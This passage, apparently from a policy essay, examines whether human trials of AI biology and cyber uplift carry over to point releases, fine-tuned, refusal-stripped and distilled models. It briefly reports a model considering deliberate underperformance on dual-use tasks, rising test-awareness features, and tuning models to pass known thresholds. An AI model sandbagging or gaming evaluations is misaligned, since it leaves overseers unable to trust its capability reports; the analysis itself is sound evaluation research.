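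Even the reported results of a single trial have changed. In November 2025, Anthropic reported an average of 5.8 critical failures and a score of 0.668 for Opus 4.5. By February 2026, it was reporting 5.6 and 0.61 for the same model. The changes are small, but the failure count improved while the score got worse, so uniformly stricter or more lenient marking wouldn't explain both.

The human and automated results don't always come from the same version of a model, either. For each automated test, Anthropic reports the highest score among several snapshots taken during training. The people in the trials used one earlier snapshot without safeguards. Anthropic relies on automated evaluations to conclude that this snapshot was about as capable as the released model. Even applying a trial's result to the released version of the same model therefore assumes that automated tests predict what people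 can do with it, which is the assumption the paired results are supposed to test. With Mythos 5, Anthropic didn't compare the earlier snapshot directly with the final model, but expected their dangerous capabilities to be broadly similar.

Anthropic's other human trials add little evidence. In one, molecular biologists had up to 20 hours to design new biological workflows, and those using a model scored about twice as high as the control group. Opus 4.6 clearly outperformed Opus 4.5 on the automated creative biology questions, but Anthropic found no significant difference between the people using the two models. In another trial, ten biologists used Mythos Preview to plan catastrophic scenarios, and graders considered the results consistent with those from earlier generations of models. In both cases, automated scores rose without a visible improvement in the human results, but groups of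 this size could easily miss a real improvement.

Anthropic has also changed what it counts as a worrying result. For Opus 4.5, it registered in advance that an uplift of more than 2 or an average of fewer than 4.5 critical failures would be an important signal. Opus 4.5's uplift was 1.97, just short of the first threshold. Before testing Mythos Preview, Anthropic lowered the failure threshold to 1.8, after further analysis and advice from experts. Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, which would have met the old criterion but was far from meeting the new one.

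The new limit is easier to defend than its timing suggests. If each of the 18 steps had the same independent chance of success, an average of 6.6 critical failures would leave about 0.03% of protocols free of them. That share would be 0.7% at an average of 4.3 failures, 15% at 1.8 and about 40% at 0.9. Real failures aren't independent, and Anthropic stresses that even a perfect protocol would be hard to carry out. Still, the calculation shows why the same reduction in average failures can matter much more when the average is already low.

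### How little a handful of models can establish

Automated tests seem to predict human results better when two older models are included. Anthropic reports that people using Claude Sonnet 3.7 averaged 9.57 critical failures and those using Opus 4 averaged 8.36. Failures fell by more than half from Sonnet 3.7 to Mythos Preview, while Claude models improved on most automated tests, so test scores and failures would probably be strongly correlated.

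Such a correlation would be much less informative than it looked. Suppose that a benchmark and a human trial had a correlation of 0.9 across five models. The usual way to calculate a confidence interval is to convert the correlation r to

z = ½ × ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

which has a standard error of 1/√(n − 3) for n models. Here z is 1.47 and the standard error is 0.71. The 95% interval for z runs from 0.09 to 2.86, and converting it back gives a correlation between 0.09 and 0.99. The benchmark might predict human results almost perfectly or hardly at all. With three models, the formula gives no interval, because it would require dividing by zero.

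It would take about 14 models to narrow the confidence interval for a correlation of 0.9 to between 0.71 and 0.97. With ten people per model, that means 140 participants plus a control group, not many more than Hong and colleagues enrolled to study one changing mix of models. A large developer could therefore afford such a study. However, small groups also make a good benchmark look worse than it is. Suppose the true average number of failures had a standard deviation of 1 across models, and individual protocols for the same model had a standard deviation of 2. With groups of ten, a benchmark that correlated perfectly with the true averages would then show a correlation of only about 0.85 with the measured ones.

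Any two things that improve over time will be correlated, even if one has no effect on the other. Newer models score higher on benchmarks, but their users have also had more practice with AI, and Anthropic has changed the length of its trials. A better study would test old and new models at the same time, under the same conditions, with participants assigned to them at random. It would also include models released close together. Almost any biology test could distinguish Sonnet 3.7 from Mythos Preview, but a developer deciding about a point release needs a test that can rank two models of nearly equal ability.

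A stronger successor is also outside the range of models that people have tested. If the number of working protocols rises slowly at first and then steeply, as in the calculation with 18 steps, a line fitted to older models will underestimate what people can do with a newer one, and the prediction would be least reliable for the most capable models, which are the most likely to be dangerous.

### When people do worse than the model alone

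A model's score when tested alone is also weak evidence of how much its ability helps users. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested this with 1,298 people in the UK. They wrote ten medical scenarios and asked participants what might be wrong and what to do about it, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance. They randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or their usual method at home.

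When tested without users, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in less than 44.2%, no better than the control group. The models mentioned a relevant condition in most conversations, but users often left it out of their answers. Users also gave the models incomplete descriptions of the problem.

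In this study, GPT-4o alone chose the right course of action in 64.7% of cases and Llama 3 in 48.8%, but neither model's users did better than the control group. Tests of the models alone would still show which one gives users better results if users always fell short by about the same amount, but these results suggest that they don't. Simulated conversations, in which a second language model played the patient, didn't predict how real users would fail either.

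The three models date from 2024, and participants had little reason to persist with an imaginary illness. Someone trying to build a weapon might spend months learning to get more out of a model. The size of the gap therefore probably doesn't apply to dangerous capabilities, but the study shows that a large difference between models can disappear when people use them.

Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a much larger benefit in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. They gave novices eight sets of computer-based biology tasks relevant to biosecurity, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with access to language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Four of the task sets also had results from experts using the internet, and the novices with models beat those experts on three. But the models often did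 better alone than with a novice, so the novices weren't getting the full benefit of the models.

Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial, by contrast, found no detectable benefit on its main endpoint. The two studies are compatible, because a novice at a computer can often copy the model's answer, while a novice in a laboratory still has to carry it out. Together they show that even a human trial can poorly predict the result of another. Ho and Berg add that trials with written answers can't measure the manual skill that people acquire only by doing experiments. They think sceptics sometimes exaggerate the importance of this skill, but expect that only physical trials could settle how much it matters.

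Anthropic's virology trial suggests the opposite. Anthropic had Mythos Preview write five protocols on its own, with additional software tools. These averaged 4.0 critical failures, compared with 4.3 for biologists using the model. Five protocols are too few to show that the model does better alone, but the biologists evidently didn't add much. For this written task, letting the model work alone might be a reasonable substitute for a trial with biologists. Both use the same task and rubric, so any difference in results comes from the people and not from the test. A developer would learn much less about beginners this way, because they may not recognise a good protocol or know what to ask for.

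### Tests that have stopped separating models

A test that once predicted human results can stop doing so as models improve, which is called saturation. Models may score so close to full marks that the test can no longer distinguish them. Or they may score too high for the result to be reassuring, in which case the test still ranks them but can no longer rule out dangerous capabilities.

Ho and Berg found that models mostly scored below human experts on public biology benchmarks in early 2023, but had approached full marks on most of them by June 2025. This matters because benchmarks made up roughly 40% of Anthropic's biological risk evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Some benchmarks were also doubtful substitutes for real work from the start. One tests whether models can find errors that its designers inserted into published protocols, although anyone attempting the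 procedure could look up the correct version.

Anthropic's own tests showed the same pattern. Opus 4.5 passed the lower thresholds on three of six short tasks in computational biology, and Opus 4.6 passed all six a few months later. Anthropic then described its automated benchmarks for more advanced biological threats as "largely saturated" and relied mainly on human trials and expert red teaming. This makes it harder to justify skipping human studies for later models, because Anthropic turned to them when the automated tests stopped being informative.

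The virology questions with images are an example of the second kind of saturation. Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview both scored more than twice the expert average. The test can still separate the two models, and a higher score still probably means more knowledge. But nobody knows whether that extra knowledge helps a user once the model outscores experts. It would hardly matter if something else, such as bench skill, limits the user, but it would matter a lot if it eliminates one of the last few mistakes that would have ruined the work.

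Developers replace tests that models have saturated, which interrupts the record they would need to check whether scores predict human results. Anthropic's biological risk evaluations for Mythos 5 kept only the two long virology tasks, the virology questions and the DNA-screening test from the automated tests it had used for Opus 4.5. The list for Mythos 5 doesn't include the virology protocol trial. A developer that wants to learn which scores predict human results has to keep running some old tests after they stop being useful for decisions, or run the new tests on old models.

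Saturation can also hide gradual change. Anthropic didn't use its creative biology questions as strong evidence for ruling out dangerous capabilities, partly because it couldn't say what score would be worrying. It feared a "frog-boiling effect", in which gradual changes would hide that a model had crossed an important threshold.

### Whether scores can still set an upper bound

A developer might accept all of this and reply that an upper-bound claim needs much less. It requires only that people never get further with a model that scores lower on every relevant test. The relationship between scores and outcomes could otherwise be irregular.

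Ho and Berg partly support this reply by arguing that poor benchmark results are a good sign, while good results are ambiguous. If a model can't answer basic questions about a procedure, it is unlikely to guide someone through it. But this argument doesn't apply to a successor that scores slightly below a very capable reference model, because its scores are still high. The successor has the basic knowledge that the tests measure, so the developer can't argue that it lacks something essential. The developer has to assume instead that the tests cover every ability in which the successor might have improved.

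Claude Mythos 5 shows how that assumption can fail. On the main automated tests for known biological weapons, Anthropic reported scores at or slightly below those of Mythos Preview:

| Evaluation | Mythos Preview | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| First long virology task | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| Second long virology task | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Virology questions with images | 0.57 | 0.56 |

A panel of biodefence specialists from Deloitte judged that Mythos 5 outperformed Mythos Preview overall, with more realistic plans and better criticism of its own work. Anthropic concluded from its evaluations as a whole that Mythos 5 had made significant gains. A developer relying only on the three tests above could have concluded that it was no more capable than Mythos Preview.

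Mythos 5 scored lower on the long tasks because it gave shorter answers than Opus 4.7 and often skipped small steps that earned points on the rubric. Anthropic didn't regard this as a loss of ability. An expert may not need those steps, and a beginner could ask for them. The rubric was partly measuring how much the model wrote, so a change in style lowered the score even though the model had become more useful.

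Another exercise suggests how useful the model had become. Anthropic paired each of six biologists with a specialist in using language models and asked each pair to design a way of protecting crops against a hypothetical engineered disease. Three of the biologists specialized in plant disease. Two of the three pairs without a plant disease specialist did better than all three pairs with one. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI, whereas the pairs had 16 hours. No group worked without the model or with Mythos Preview, so the exercise can't show how much of this usefulness was new. But unlike the three virology tests, it measured whether a model could make up for missing specialist knowledge.

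Mythos 5 does not conclusively refute the upper-bound reply. The Deloitte panel gave a judgement rather than measuring what users achieved, and Anthropic designed several of its human exercises differently from the earlier ones. Other automated tests did detect an improvement. Mythos 5 outperformed every earlier model at predicting the best RNA sequences, and it had the highest median score in all five versions of the gene-therapy virus task. These results would have alerted a developer who required the successor to score no higher on any test, but not one who considered only the tests for known weapons. Anthropic made no upper-bound claim for Mythos 5, and ran new human evaluations because the model advanced the frontier.

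For Opus 4.6, the automated tests were wrong in the other direction. It scored higher than Opus 4.5 on the virology and creative biology questions, but people didn't visibly achieve more with it. Under an upper-bound rule, those scores would have led to a human study that found nothing new. That mistake is tolerable because the developer loses time and money but no one is left unprotected.

Because only higher scores trigger the rule, anything that makes the successor seem less capable than it is makes false reassurance more likely. Technical faults can do this. After releasing Opus 4.8, Anthropic discovered that failed tool calls had affected some of the model's biology evaluations, though the corrected scores were only slightly different. A model might also underperform deliberately. The version of Mythos 5 without safeguards sometimes considered refusing or underperforming on a small share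 of harmful or dual-use biology tasks. Anthropic doesn't think this changed its conclusions, but a developer making an upper-bound claim should look for such behaviour more carefully in the successor than in the reference model.

Claims about overall capability are even harder to check. In July 2026, Anthropic described Claude Opus 5 as "not more capable overall" than Fable 5. A model can be weaker overall but better at a skill that a particular group of users lacks. To support an upper bound on what people could do with a new model, a developer would have to compare the two models on the abilities that limited people in the human study, such as diagnosing a failed experiment or noticing that a plan won't work.

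The most promising automated test may be to give models the human trial's own task. A developer could have the reference model and its successor each write several virology protocols alone. Graders would then score the mixed set against the original rubric without knowing which model wrote each protocol. Testing older models the same way would show whether those that wrote better protocols alone also helped biologists more. Anthropic already has human results for five models on this task. The exercise would need graders' time but no new participants.

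## Point releases, fine-tuned variants and distilled models

Besides a successor's test scores, a developer knows how it made the model, which gives some idea of what may have changed. The history of a point release, fine-tuned variant or distilled model makes some claims about it easier to defend than others, but doesn't replace testing the model itself.

### What a small version number can hide

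Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded fully in 8.8% of attempts on one cyber test, compared with 1.2% for Opus 4.7, even though its score on Anthropic's index of general capability was only slightly higher (155.5, up from 154.1). The table shows how much Opus 4.8 closed the gap between Opus 4.7 and the stronger Mythos Preview. All cyber scores, here and in the table, are without safeguards.

| Measure | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 | Mythos Preview | Share of gap closed |
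|---|---|---|---|---|
| General capability index | 154.1 | 155.5 | 158.3 | 33% |
| First cyber test, full success | 1.2% | 8.8% | 70.8% | 11% |
| First cyber test, at least partial success | 35.2% | 68.8% | 86.8% | 65% |
| Second cyber test | 73.1% | 78.8% | 83.1% | 57% |
| Virology questions with images | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.574 | None (score fell) |

Opus 4.8 had 22 full successes in 250 attempts and Opus 4.7 had 3. The attempts weren't fully independent, so a standard confidence interval would be too narrow, but partial successes also nearly doubled, so chance is unlikely to explain the increase. Opus 4.8 scored slightly lower than Opus 4.7 on the virology questions. An index that averages many tests can't show such differences, and Anthropic calculated the one for Opus 4.8 from only 11 tests, compared with 25 for earlier launches.

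The partial successes also suggest how a later point release could bring a much larger jump. About 3% of Opus 4.7's partial successes became full successes, compared with 13% for Opus 4.8 and 82% for Mythos Preview. If a new version of Opus 4.8 got no better at the early steps but finished as reliably as Mythos Preview, its full success rate would rise from 8.8% to about 56%. A developer that tracks only full successes could therefore have very little warning of such a jump.

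With safeguards on, both Opus models scored zero on the first cyber test, and the success rate on the second fell from 7.1% for the old version to 1.0% for the new one. These results suggest that the new version, as sold, is no more dangerous than the old one, and perhaps less, as long as the safeguards hold. They don't measure what the model could do for someone who got around the safeguards.

It is therefore rarely safe to claim that a point release has the same capability as its predecessor. If Opus 4.7 had been the last model tested in a human cyber study, the result would not have carried over to Opus 4.8. The claim that Opus 4.8 is no more capable than Mythos Preview is much easier to defend, since Opus 4.8 scored lower on every row of the table. If no stronger model has been tested in a human study, the developer has to argue that the difference between the two versions is too small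 to matter. It then needs a separate margin for each dangerous capability, because a margin on the general index would not have flagged the increase in cyber capability.

Snapshots from a single training run can also differ in their capabilities. Anthropic found that some snapshots of Opus 4.6 did better on tests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, while others did better on cyber or autonomy tests. It also searched about 200 tasks and found eight where a later snapshot did clearly worse than an earlier one. On three of them, later snapshots had started to refuse, but a version without safeguards still scored highly. On two other weapons-related tasks, scores fell with hardly any refusals. Anthropic had no clear explanation, though a brief investigation pointed to harmless variation in behavior.

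To support either claim, the developer should run all its tests of dangerous capabilities on the final version, without safeguards, report partial progress, and compare the results directly with those of the last model tested in a human study. Running only the tests that seem relevant to the new training would take less work but could miss dangerous capabilities. For example, Anthropic describes the improvements in Opus 4.8 as better software engineering, tool use and office work, and a reader could easily overlook how those skills might help with cyberattacks.

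### Whether outsiders can tell which version they are using

The developer knows which version it tested, but outsiders often can't tell whether they are using that version. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that sell access to their own models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and found that none gives outsiders a way to verify that the model answering a request is the one in the published evaluation.

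All nine companies offer versioned names for their models, seven publish numerical safety results, and six compare results between versions. But it is hard to link the results to specific versions. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 refers to "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", whereas the company's API offers dated versions, and the card doesn't specify which of them produced the results. Anthropic came closest to linking them, because it names a fixed version that customers can call. However, some of its dangerous-capability scores are the highest from several internal snapshots, so they don't all describe the model on sale.

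Many customers use an alias, a name that points to whichever version is current. Only two of the nine companies publish a central list of what their aliases point to. Over nineteen months, DeepSeek changed the model behind the alias "deepseek-chat" through ten documented releases. A company can also change the instructions, safety classifiers or routing around a model without changing its weights. None of the seven companies with a consumer chatbot disclosed which dated version the chatbot was running.

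Outsiders can't easily close this gap by running their own tests. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine companies restrict benchmarking, either explicitly or through broad clauses against building competing products. But it is technically possible to detect whether a model has changed. Replicate, which hosts other developers' models, labels each version with a hash, a fingerprint that changes if the files change. An evaluator who records the hash can later check that the files are identical.

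The study covers only what companies disclose, so it doesn't show that any of them secretly replaced a model after testing it. One person did the scoring, and a co-author checked whether the evidence supported it but didn't score independently. Still, the finding matters to anyone who has to take a carried-over result on trust. A regulator who is told that a trial of one version covers another can't confirm from public information which versions are meant. Independent researchers have the same problem during a long trial. If they use an alias, the model behind it could change between the first session and the last, so they should record the dated version at every session.

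Abraham and Bucknall propose that a company should re-evaluate a model when its benchmark scores or refusals shift by more than a set amount, or when it gains a new dangerous capability. Smaller changes in behavior would require updated documentation, and changes to the surrounding software would require disclosure. Their numerical thresholds are only illustrations. A company could tune a model to stay within the thresholds on known tests while it changed in other ways, so they suggest using rotating or secret tests.

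### What fine-tuning changes

Fine-tuning can make a model more dangerous by teaching it something new or by weakening its refusals. A test score can mix up the two. If a model refuses a share r of the questions and answers a share a of the others correctly, its score is

(1 − r) × a

A model that refuses 80% of questions and gets half of the rest right scores 10%. Fine-tuning that removed every refusal would raise the score to 50% without teaching the model anything. To measure how much skill fine-tuning added, the developer has to compare non-refusing versions of the model from before and after it.

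The same distinction determines whether an earlier human study still applies. A study whose participants used a version without refusals already covers a variant that has only lost its refusals, so the developer just has to show that fine-tuning added no relevant skill. If participants used the model with its safeguards on, the result depended partly on those safeguards, and a variant that has lost them needs a new study even if fine-tuning added no skill.

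Anthropic used a version without safeguards for its human trials of Opus 4.6, so those results don't depend on refusals. In Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial, the models ran without safety classifiers, but these are separate programs that screen conversations, and switching them off doesn't remove refusals a model learned in training. A developer who wants to apply the results of such a trial to fine-tuned variants should find out how often the models declined to help.

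Customers can weaken a model's safeguards unintentionally by fine-tuning it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned several models on ordinary encyclopedia text. Some of the models had a safeguard, added after their main training, that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful topics. That safeguard quickly stopped working, even though the text was unrelated to biological threats. A hospital that trains a model on its own records could have the same effect, so a harmless purpose isn't evidence that a variant is as safe as the original.

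### OpenAI's worst-case version of gpt-oss

A developer that publishes a model's weights can't test every variant in advance, but it can try to build the most dangerous one itself. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI did this before releasing gpt-oss. The researchers imagined an adversary with expert staff and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could train an existing model further but couldn't build one as good from scratch.

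The team first trained gpt-oss to comply with harmful requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its general abilities. The team then trained versions to be as capable as possible in biology (with web access) and in cybersecurity. It compared them with OpenAI's o3, a stronger model that OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" threshold in both areas. A model meets that threshold in biology if it can give beginners meaningful help to create known threats.

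The fine-tuned version scored substantially higher than the released model on many biology tests, mostly because it no longer refused and had web access, and partly because it was more skilled. On one set of long questions, the released model scored zero because it always refused, while the fine-tuned version did better than human experts. On finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, the fine-tuned version stayed below the experts even after training aimed at that weakness. The released model's scores would therefore have been a poor guide to the fine-tuned version's ability on the long questions, but a reasonable guide to its ability to find protocol mistakes.

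On the cyber tasks, the gains were small enough to be due to chance. The original model hadn't refused any of these tasks, so removing refusals couldn't help, and web access was rarely useful. Most failures had general causes, such as managing time badly or giving up on a promising approach too soon. Other methods of improving the model's performance added at most four percentage points.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's internal safety group reviewed this work and concluded that even the fine-tuned versions hadn't reached the High threshold in either area. This is an upper-bound argument like the one for Opus 4.8, but it covers a whole class of successors. If the most dangerous version OpenAI could build is acceptable, variants built by less capable teams should be too.

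The strength of that bound depends on the comparison with o3. On OpenAI's own biology tests, the fine-tuned model scored one point higher than o3 on one and lower on the others. On four tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, the two scored about the same on average. For biology, it would be safer to treat this as a small difference than as an upper bound, and so to require a margin. Wallace and colleagues also used only automated tests. No beginners used the fine-tuned model, so the study estimates how capable a variant could be, but not what people could do with it.

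The team may not have found the worst case either. It had fairly little specialised training data, gave the model only basic tools, and didn't put back the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the training data. Someone with better methods could do more, and nobody can recall weights once people have downloaded them. Fine-tuning added little cyber capability, perhaps because the starting model kept running into general problems. A newer model without those problems might gain more from the same training, so a developer should repeat the exercise for each generation of open models.

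### Models that never learned the subject

A developer could make fine-tuned variants safer by filtering dangerous material out of the original model's training data. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data filtered to remove text related to biological threats. The strictest filter removed 8% to 9% of the documents. The filtered models did much worse on questions about biological threats but as well as the others on unrelated tests.

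The filtered models also resisted later fine-tuning, holding up through 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens (word fragments) of threat-related biology text. According to O'Brien and colleagues, a few hundred steps of further training, or fewer, can usually undo safeguards that a developer adds after the main training. The filtered models' resistance makes an upper-bound claim more plausible for their variants, because someone would have to teach the missing subject, not just restore knowledge that a safeguard had hidden.

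But the filtered models still did well when given a passage containing the answer, as they might be if they could search the web. The scrambling safeguard helped against this, so the two defences complement each other, but no combination withstood fine-tuning and supplied text together. Testing a variant without search or documents would therefore miss part of the risk. It is less clear how much this would help a beginner, since O'Brien and colleagues point out that people who can search for the information don't need the model to find it. They might still need the model's help to understand what they find.

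The models were small, and the tests were mainly multiple-choice questions about facts, with no laboratory planning. Scores on such questions can also overstate knowledge. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the original question set, while blind guessing would score about 25%. O'Brien and colleagues removed questions that models could answer from the answer choices alone, which makes their result more convincing. However, the result still concerns only knowledge, and the harder parts of a real project may depend on reasoning that the filter left intact.

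Partial filtering seems to have much less effect. OpenAI roughly halved several sets of biology-related text in the training data for gpt-oss and removed some hazardous documents. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a model of similar general ability that was trained on more of this text, and found similar biology scores. The two studies differ too much for a direct comparison, but they suggest that a developer shouldn't assume a model is less capable in a subject just because it was trained on less data about it.

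A low score after fine-tuning does not show that a model has lost an ability. O'Brien and colleagues quote Jain and others (2023), who found that fine-tuning usually puts a thin "wrapper" over a model's abilities and that a little further training can revive the abilities it hides. Developers can check for hidden abilities by briefly fine-tuning their own model. Anthropic did this with Opus 4.8 to see whether its tests had missed an ability to act covertly, and found no significant increase in success. The same kind of check on biology tasks would support an upper-bound claim for a fine-tuned variant better than its ordinary scores could.

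### Whether a student can exceed its teacher

Distillation seems to offer a simpler upper bound. A distilled model, or student, can learn from its teacher's answers, its reasoning steps or the probabilities it gives to possible next words. In on-policy distillation, the student writes its own answers and the teacher gives feedback on them. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses* (2026) traces how these methods developed. A student that only imitates its teacher seems unlikely to surpass it, and *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) states that distillation puts a ceiling on the student's performance. If that were always true, one human study of a teacher would set an upper bound for all its students.

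However, in recent experiments a student has outperformed its teacher. *Reinforcing What the Student Has Learned* (2026) reports results for a student with 8 billion parameters and a teacher with 30 billion on six benchmarks, including several mathematics competitions. The teacher averaged 73.8%. The student averaged about 65.7% with standard on-policy distillation, 67.0% with a variation of that method, and 76.1% with the paper's own method. Depending on the method, the same student ended up eight points below its teacher or two points above it, which an outsider couldn't have predicted from knowing only which model had taught which.

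*Beyond the Teacher* (2026) offers an explanation for a similar result in agents, models that act through a series of steps. Early in training, the teacher's feedback corrects the student's weak decisions faster than it erodes good choices that the teacher wouldn't have made. The student therefore combines its own strengths with the teacher's and can outperform the teacher. Later, the erosion outweighs the corrections and the student gets worse. Performance peaks at different times for different tasks, so a student released from the middle of training could beat its teacher at some tasks and not at others.

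Even when a student scores below its teacher, the teacher's score doesn't determine the size of the gap. *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-training* (2026) compared two teachers that averaged 58.98% and 58.92%. Their students averaged 58.96% and 56.88%, respectively. The second teacher had learned to reason more briefly, which seems to have made its reasoning harder for its student to reproduce. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) cites evidence that small models can struggle to learn from much stronger ones. A developer therefore can't assume that a dangerous model's student is also dangerous, or that the weaker of two teachers will produce the weaker student.

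These experiments measured mathematics and similar skills. Whether a student could surpass its teacher in virology is an open question, though there are reasons to expect a smaller effect. A student can be trained on its own correct answers to mathematics problems because those answers can be checked, but checking a laboratory protocol requires a laboratory. Facts missing from both models would also have to come from another source. Cyber tasks are more like mathematics because a program can often check whether an attempt worked, so the teacher's ability is probably least reliable as a ceiling on the student's in that domain.

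### Further training, several teachers and cheap attempts

Developers rarely stop training a model after distillation. *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling* (2025) describes a cycle that DeepSeek and others use. They train a model by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers, and collect its outputs. They then train the original model on those outputs to give it a better starting point, and apply reinforcement learning again. The final model has learned from a teacher, but the second round of reinforcement learning can enable it to do things the teacher could not.

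Researchers disagree about whether distillation or reinforcement learning improves a small model more. *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling* describes distillation as cheaper and more effective, whereas *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports larger gains from reinforcement learning. The disagreement matters little for an upper-bound claim, because a developer, or anyone who downloads the student model, can use both.

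The boundary between a distilled model and a point release is less clear than the names suggest. Anthropic started to shape the behavior of Opus 4.6 by training it on reasoning from earlier Claude models, mostly Opus 4.5, so Opus 4.5 was in a limited sense one of its teachers. After other training, Opus 4.6 outperformed Opus 4.5 on almost all of Anthropic's capability tests. It would therefore be unreasonable to treat Opus 4.5's capabilities as an upper limit for Opus 4.6, even if Opus 4.6 were called a distilled model.

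A model distilled from several teachers could exceed each of them without any unusual training, for instance by combining one teacher's knowledge of virology with another's skill at planning long projects. As with the hip implant's combined features, separate human studies of the two teachers wouldn't cover the combination.

A student's lower price can also make up for lower ability. *Revisiting Test-Time Scaling* (2025), a survey, concludes that distilled models often match or surpass larger ones on similar computing budgets. Suppose a teacher succeeds at a task 20% of the time and a student 10%, but the student costs a tenth as much to run. Ten attempts with the student then cost the same as one with the teacher, and if the attempts are independent, at least one of the ten succeeds 65% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰). This helps only a user who can tell which attempt worked, which is often easy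 with software and hard with a laboratory protocol. At least for cyber, then, the developer should compare models at equal cost as well as at equal numbers of attempts.

The claim that a student model is no more capable than its teacher is most plausible when the student had only one teacher, had no later training and scores clearly lower on every relevant test. The developer should test the student itself, with its refusals removed. The developer also has to check the student's safeguards separately, because the student may have learned the teacher's skills from helpful answers without being trained on any of its refusals. If the teacher had crossed a capability threshold, it would be reasonable to keep the teacher's safeguards as a precaution until tests show that the student falls well short of that threshold.

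### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A finding by Cloud and colleagues (2025) suggests that removing every relevant example from a student's training data is a less reliable way to keep out a dangerous ability than developers might expect. According to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), they told a teacher model to be obsessed with cats, had it continue sequences of numbers, and then trained a student on those numbers, which contained no mention of cats. The student sometimes picked up the obsession anyway, and not only when someone asked about its favorite animal.

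Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and also showed it in a small open model from the Qwen family. Another team reproduced it in a small Gemma model from Google. In each case, someone reading the training data would have missed the transfer because they would have seen only ordinary numbers.

Researchers disagree about how general the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes it to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that saves compute by training a small set of added weights and leaving the original ones unchanged. If that is right, a developer could avoid the problem by using another method. The paper focuses on open models because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so it is hard to tell whether LoRA also explains the GPT results.

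Also, the experiment concerned a preference for cats, which is much simpler than the ability to troubleshoot a failed experiment, so it gives no evidence that such skills can pass through lists of numbers. Its modest lesson for dangerous capabilities is that developers need to test the student to find out what it learned, because a clean training set shows only what they tried to leave out. The finding matters more for traits such as a willingness to help with harmful requests, which could change how much help users get even if the student's knowledge stays the same.

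### Evidence from training records and internal features

A developer might be able to avoid some of this testing by looking at how it trained the successor or at what changed inside it. Training records can at least suggest where to look for new capabilities. They show whether new data covered biology or cyber, what behavior the developer rewarded, which models supplied examples and whether any test questions leaked into the training data. Outsiders get much less information. For example, Anthropic says that it trained Opus 4.8 partly on synthetic data from other models but doesn't say which ones, so a reader can't tell whether any of them was stronger than Opus 4.7.

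Training records are weak evidence that a capability hasn't changed. Halving some of the biology text made no visible difference to gpt-oss, and training for software engineering can improve cyber skills without adding any text about attacks. A record can rule out a particular cause of change, such as added virology papers. It would support an upper bound on the capability only if the developer had removed a subject as thoroughly as O'Brien and colleagues did, and the bound would apply only when the model has no outside documents.

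Researchers can also compare a model's internal features, which are patterns of activity that often correspond to a recognisable concept. They find these features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that separates the model's activity into many patterns. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic compared several snapshots from the later part of training, selected the features whose activity had risen or fallen most, and inspected them by hand.

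Most of the changes matched what the training was meant to do. Features for uncertainty and factual accuracy became more active in tests of honesty, and features for scepticism about supernatural claims became more active in tests of whether the model flatters users by agreeing with them. A feature for spiritual and metaphysical content also became more active across a wide range of tests. Anthropic saw nothing particularly worrying. But when it applied the method to the earlier Claude Sonnet 4.5, it found an unwelcome change, a dramatic increase in features related to being tested.

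None of Anthropic's examples concerns dangerous capabilities, and it compared snapshots of one model, whereas a developer carrying over a human study has to compare two releases. The method also doesn't show how a change in a feature's activity would affect what a person could achieve. A virology feature could become more active because the model knows more, refuses more often or talks about the subject in a different style. For now, a developer could use such a comparison to decide where to test more thoroughly, but not to justify testing less.

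Looking inside a model can help more with the narrower problem of telling whether a low score reflects a lack of ability. Anthropic suppressed Opus 4.6's internal signals for being under test and for refusing, then gave it two sets of questions on practical biology. The scores didn't change significantly, so the model wasn't visibly holding back because of either signal. Anthropic cautions that these weren't its formal tests of dangerous capability, and that a model could underperform too subtly for its other checks to catch. Still, the experiment helps check whether a successor's lower scores are genuine, which they must be to support an upper-bound claim.

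The same tools might show whether a model worked out an answer or memorised it. In one geometry problem, Opus 4.6 kept working out the right answer, 24, and then writing 48. Anthropic traced this to a wrong answer that the model had apparently memorised in training. If researchers could trace answers to benchmark questions in the same way, they could tell whether a successor's higher score came from leaked answers, and the developer would know whether to discount it.

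The table lists the minimum evidence that would support carrying over a reassuring result from human tests after each kind of change. It assumes the developer already has some reason to trust its automated tests.

| Change | Main hazard | Minimum evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Point release | A large gain in one dangerous skill despite a small overall change | All dangerous-capability tests on the final version without safeguards, compared directly with the last model in a human study |
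| Fine-tuning that weakens refusals | The human result depended on safeguards that are now gone | Proof that participants used a version that didn't refuse; otherwise, a new human study |
| Fine-tuning that adds knowledge | New skill in a dangerous subject or a closely related one | Tests before and after, on versions that don't refuse, with search and documents available |
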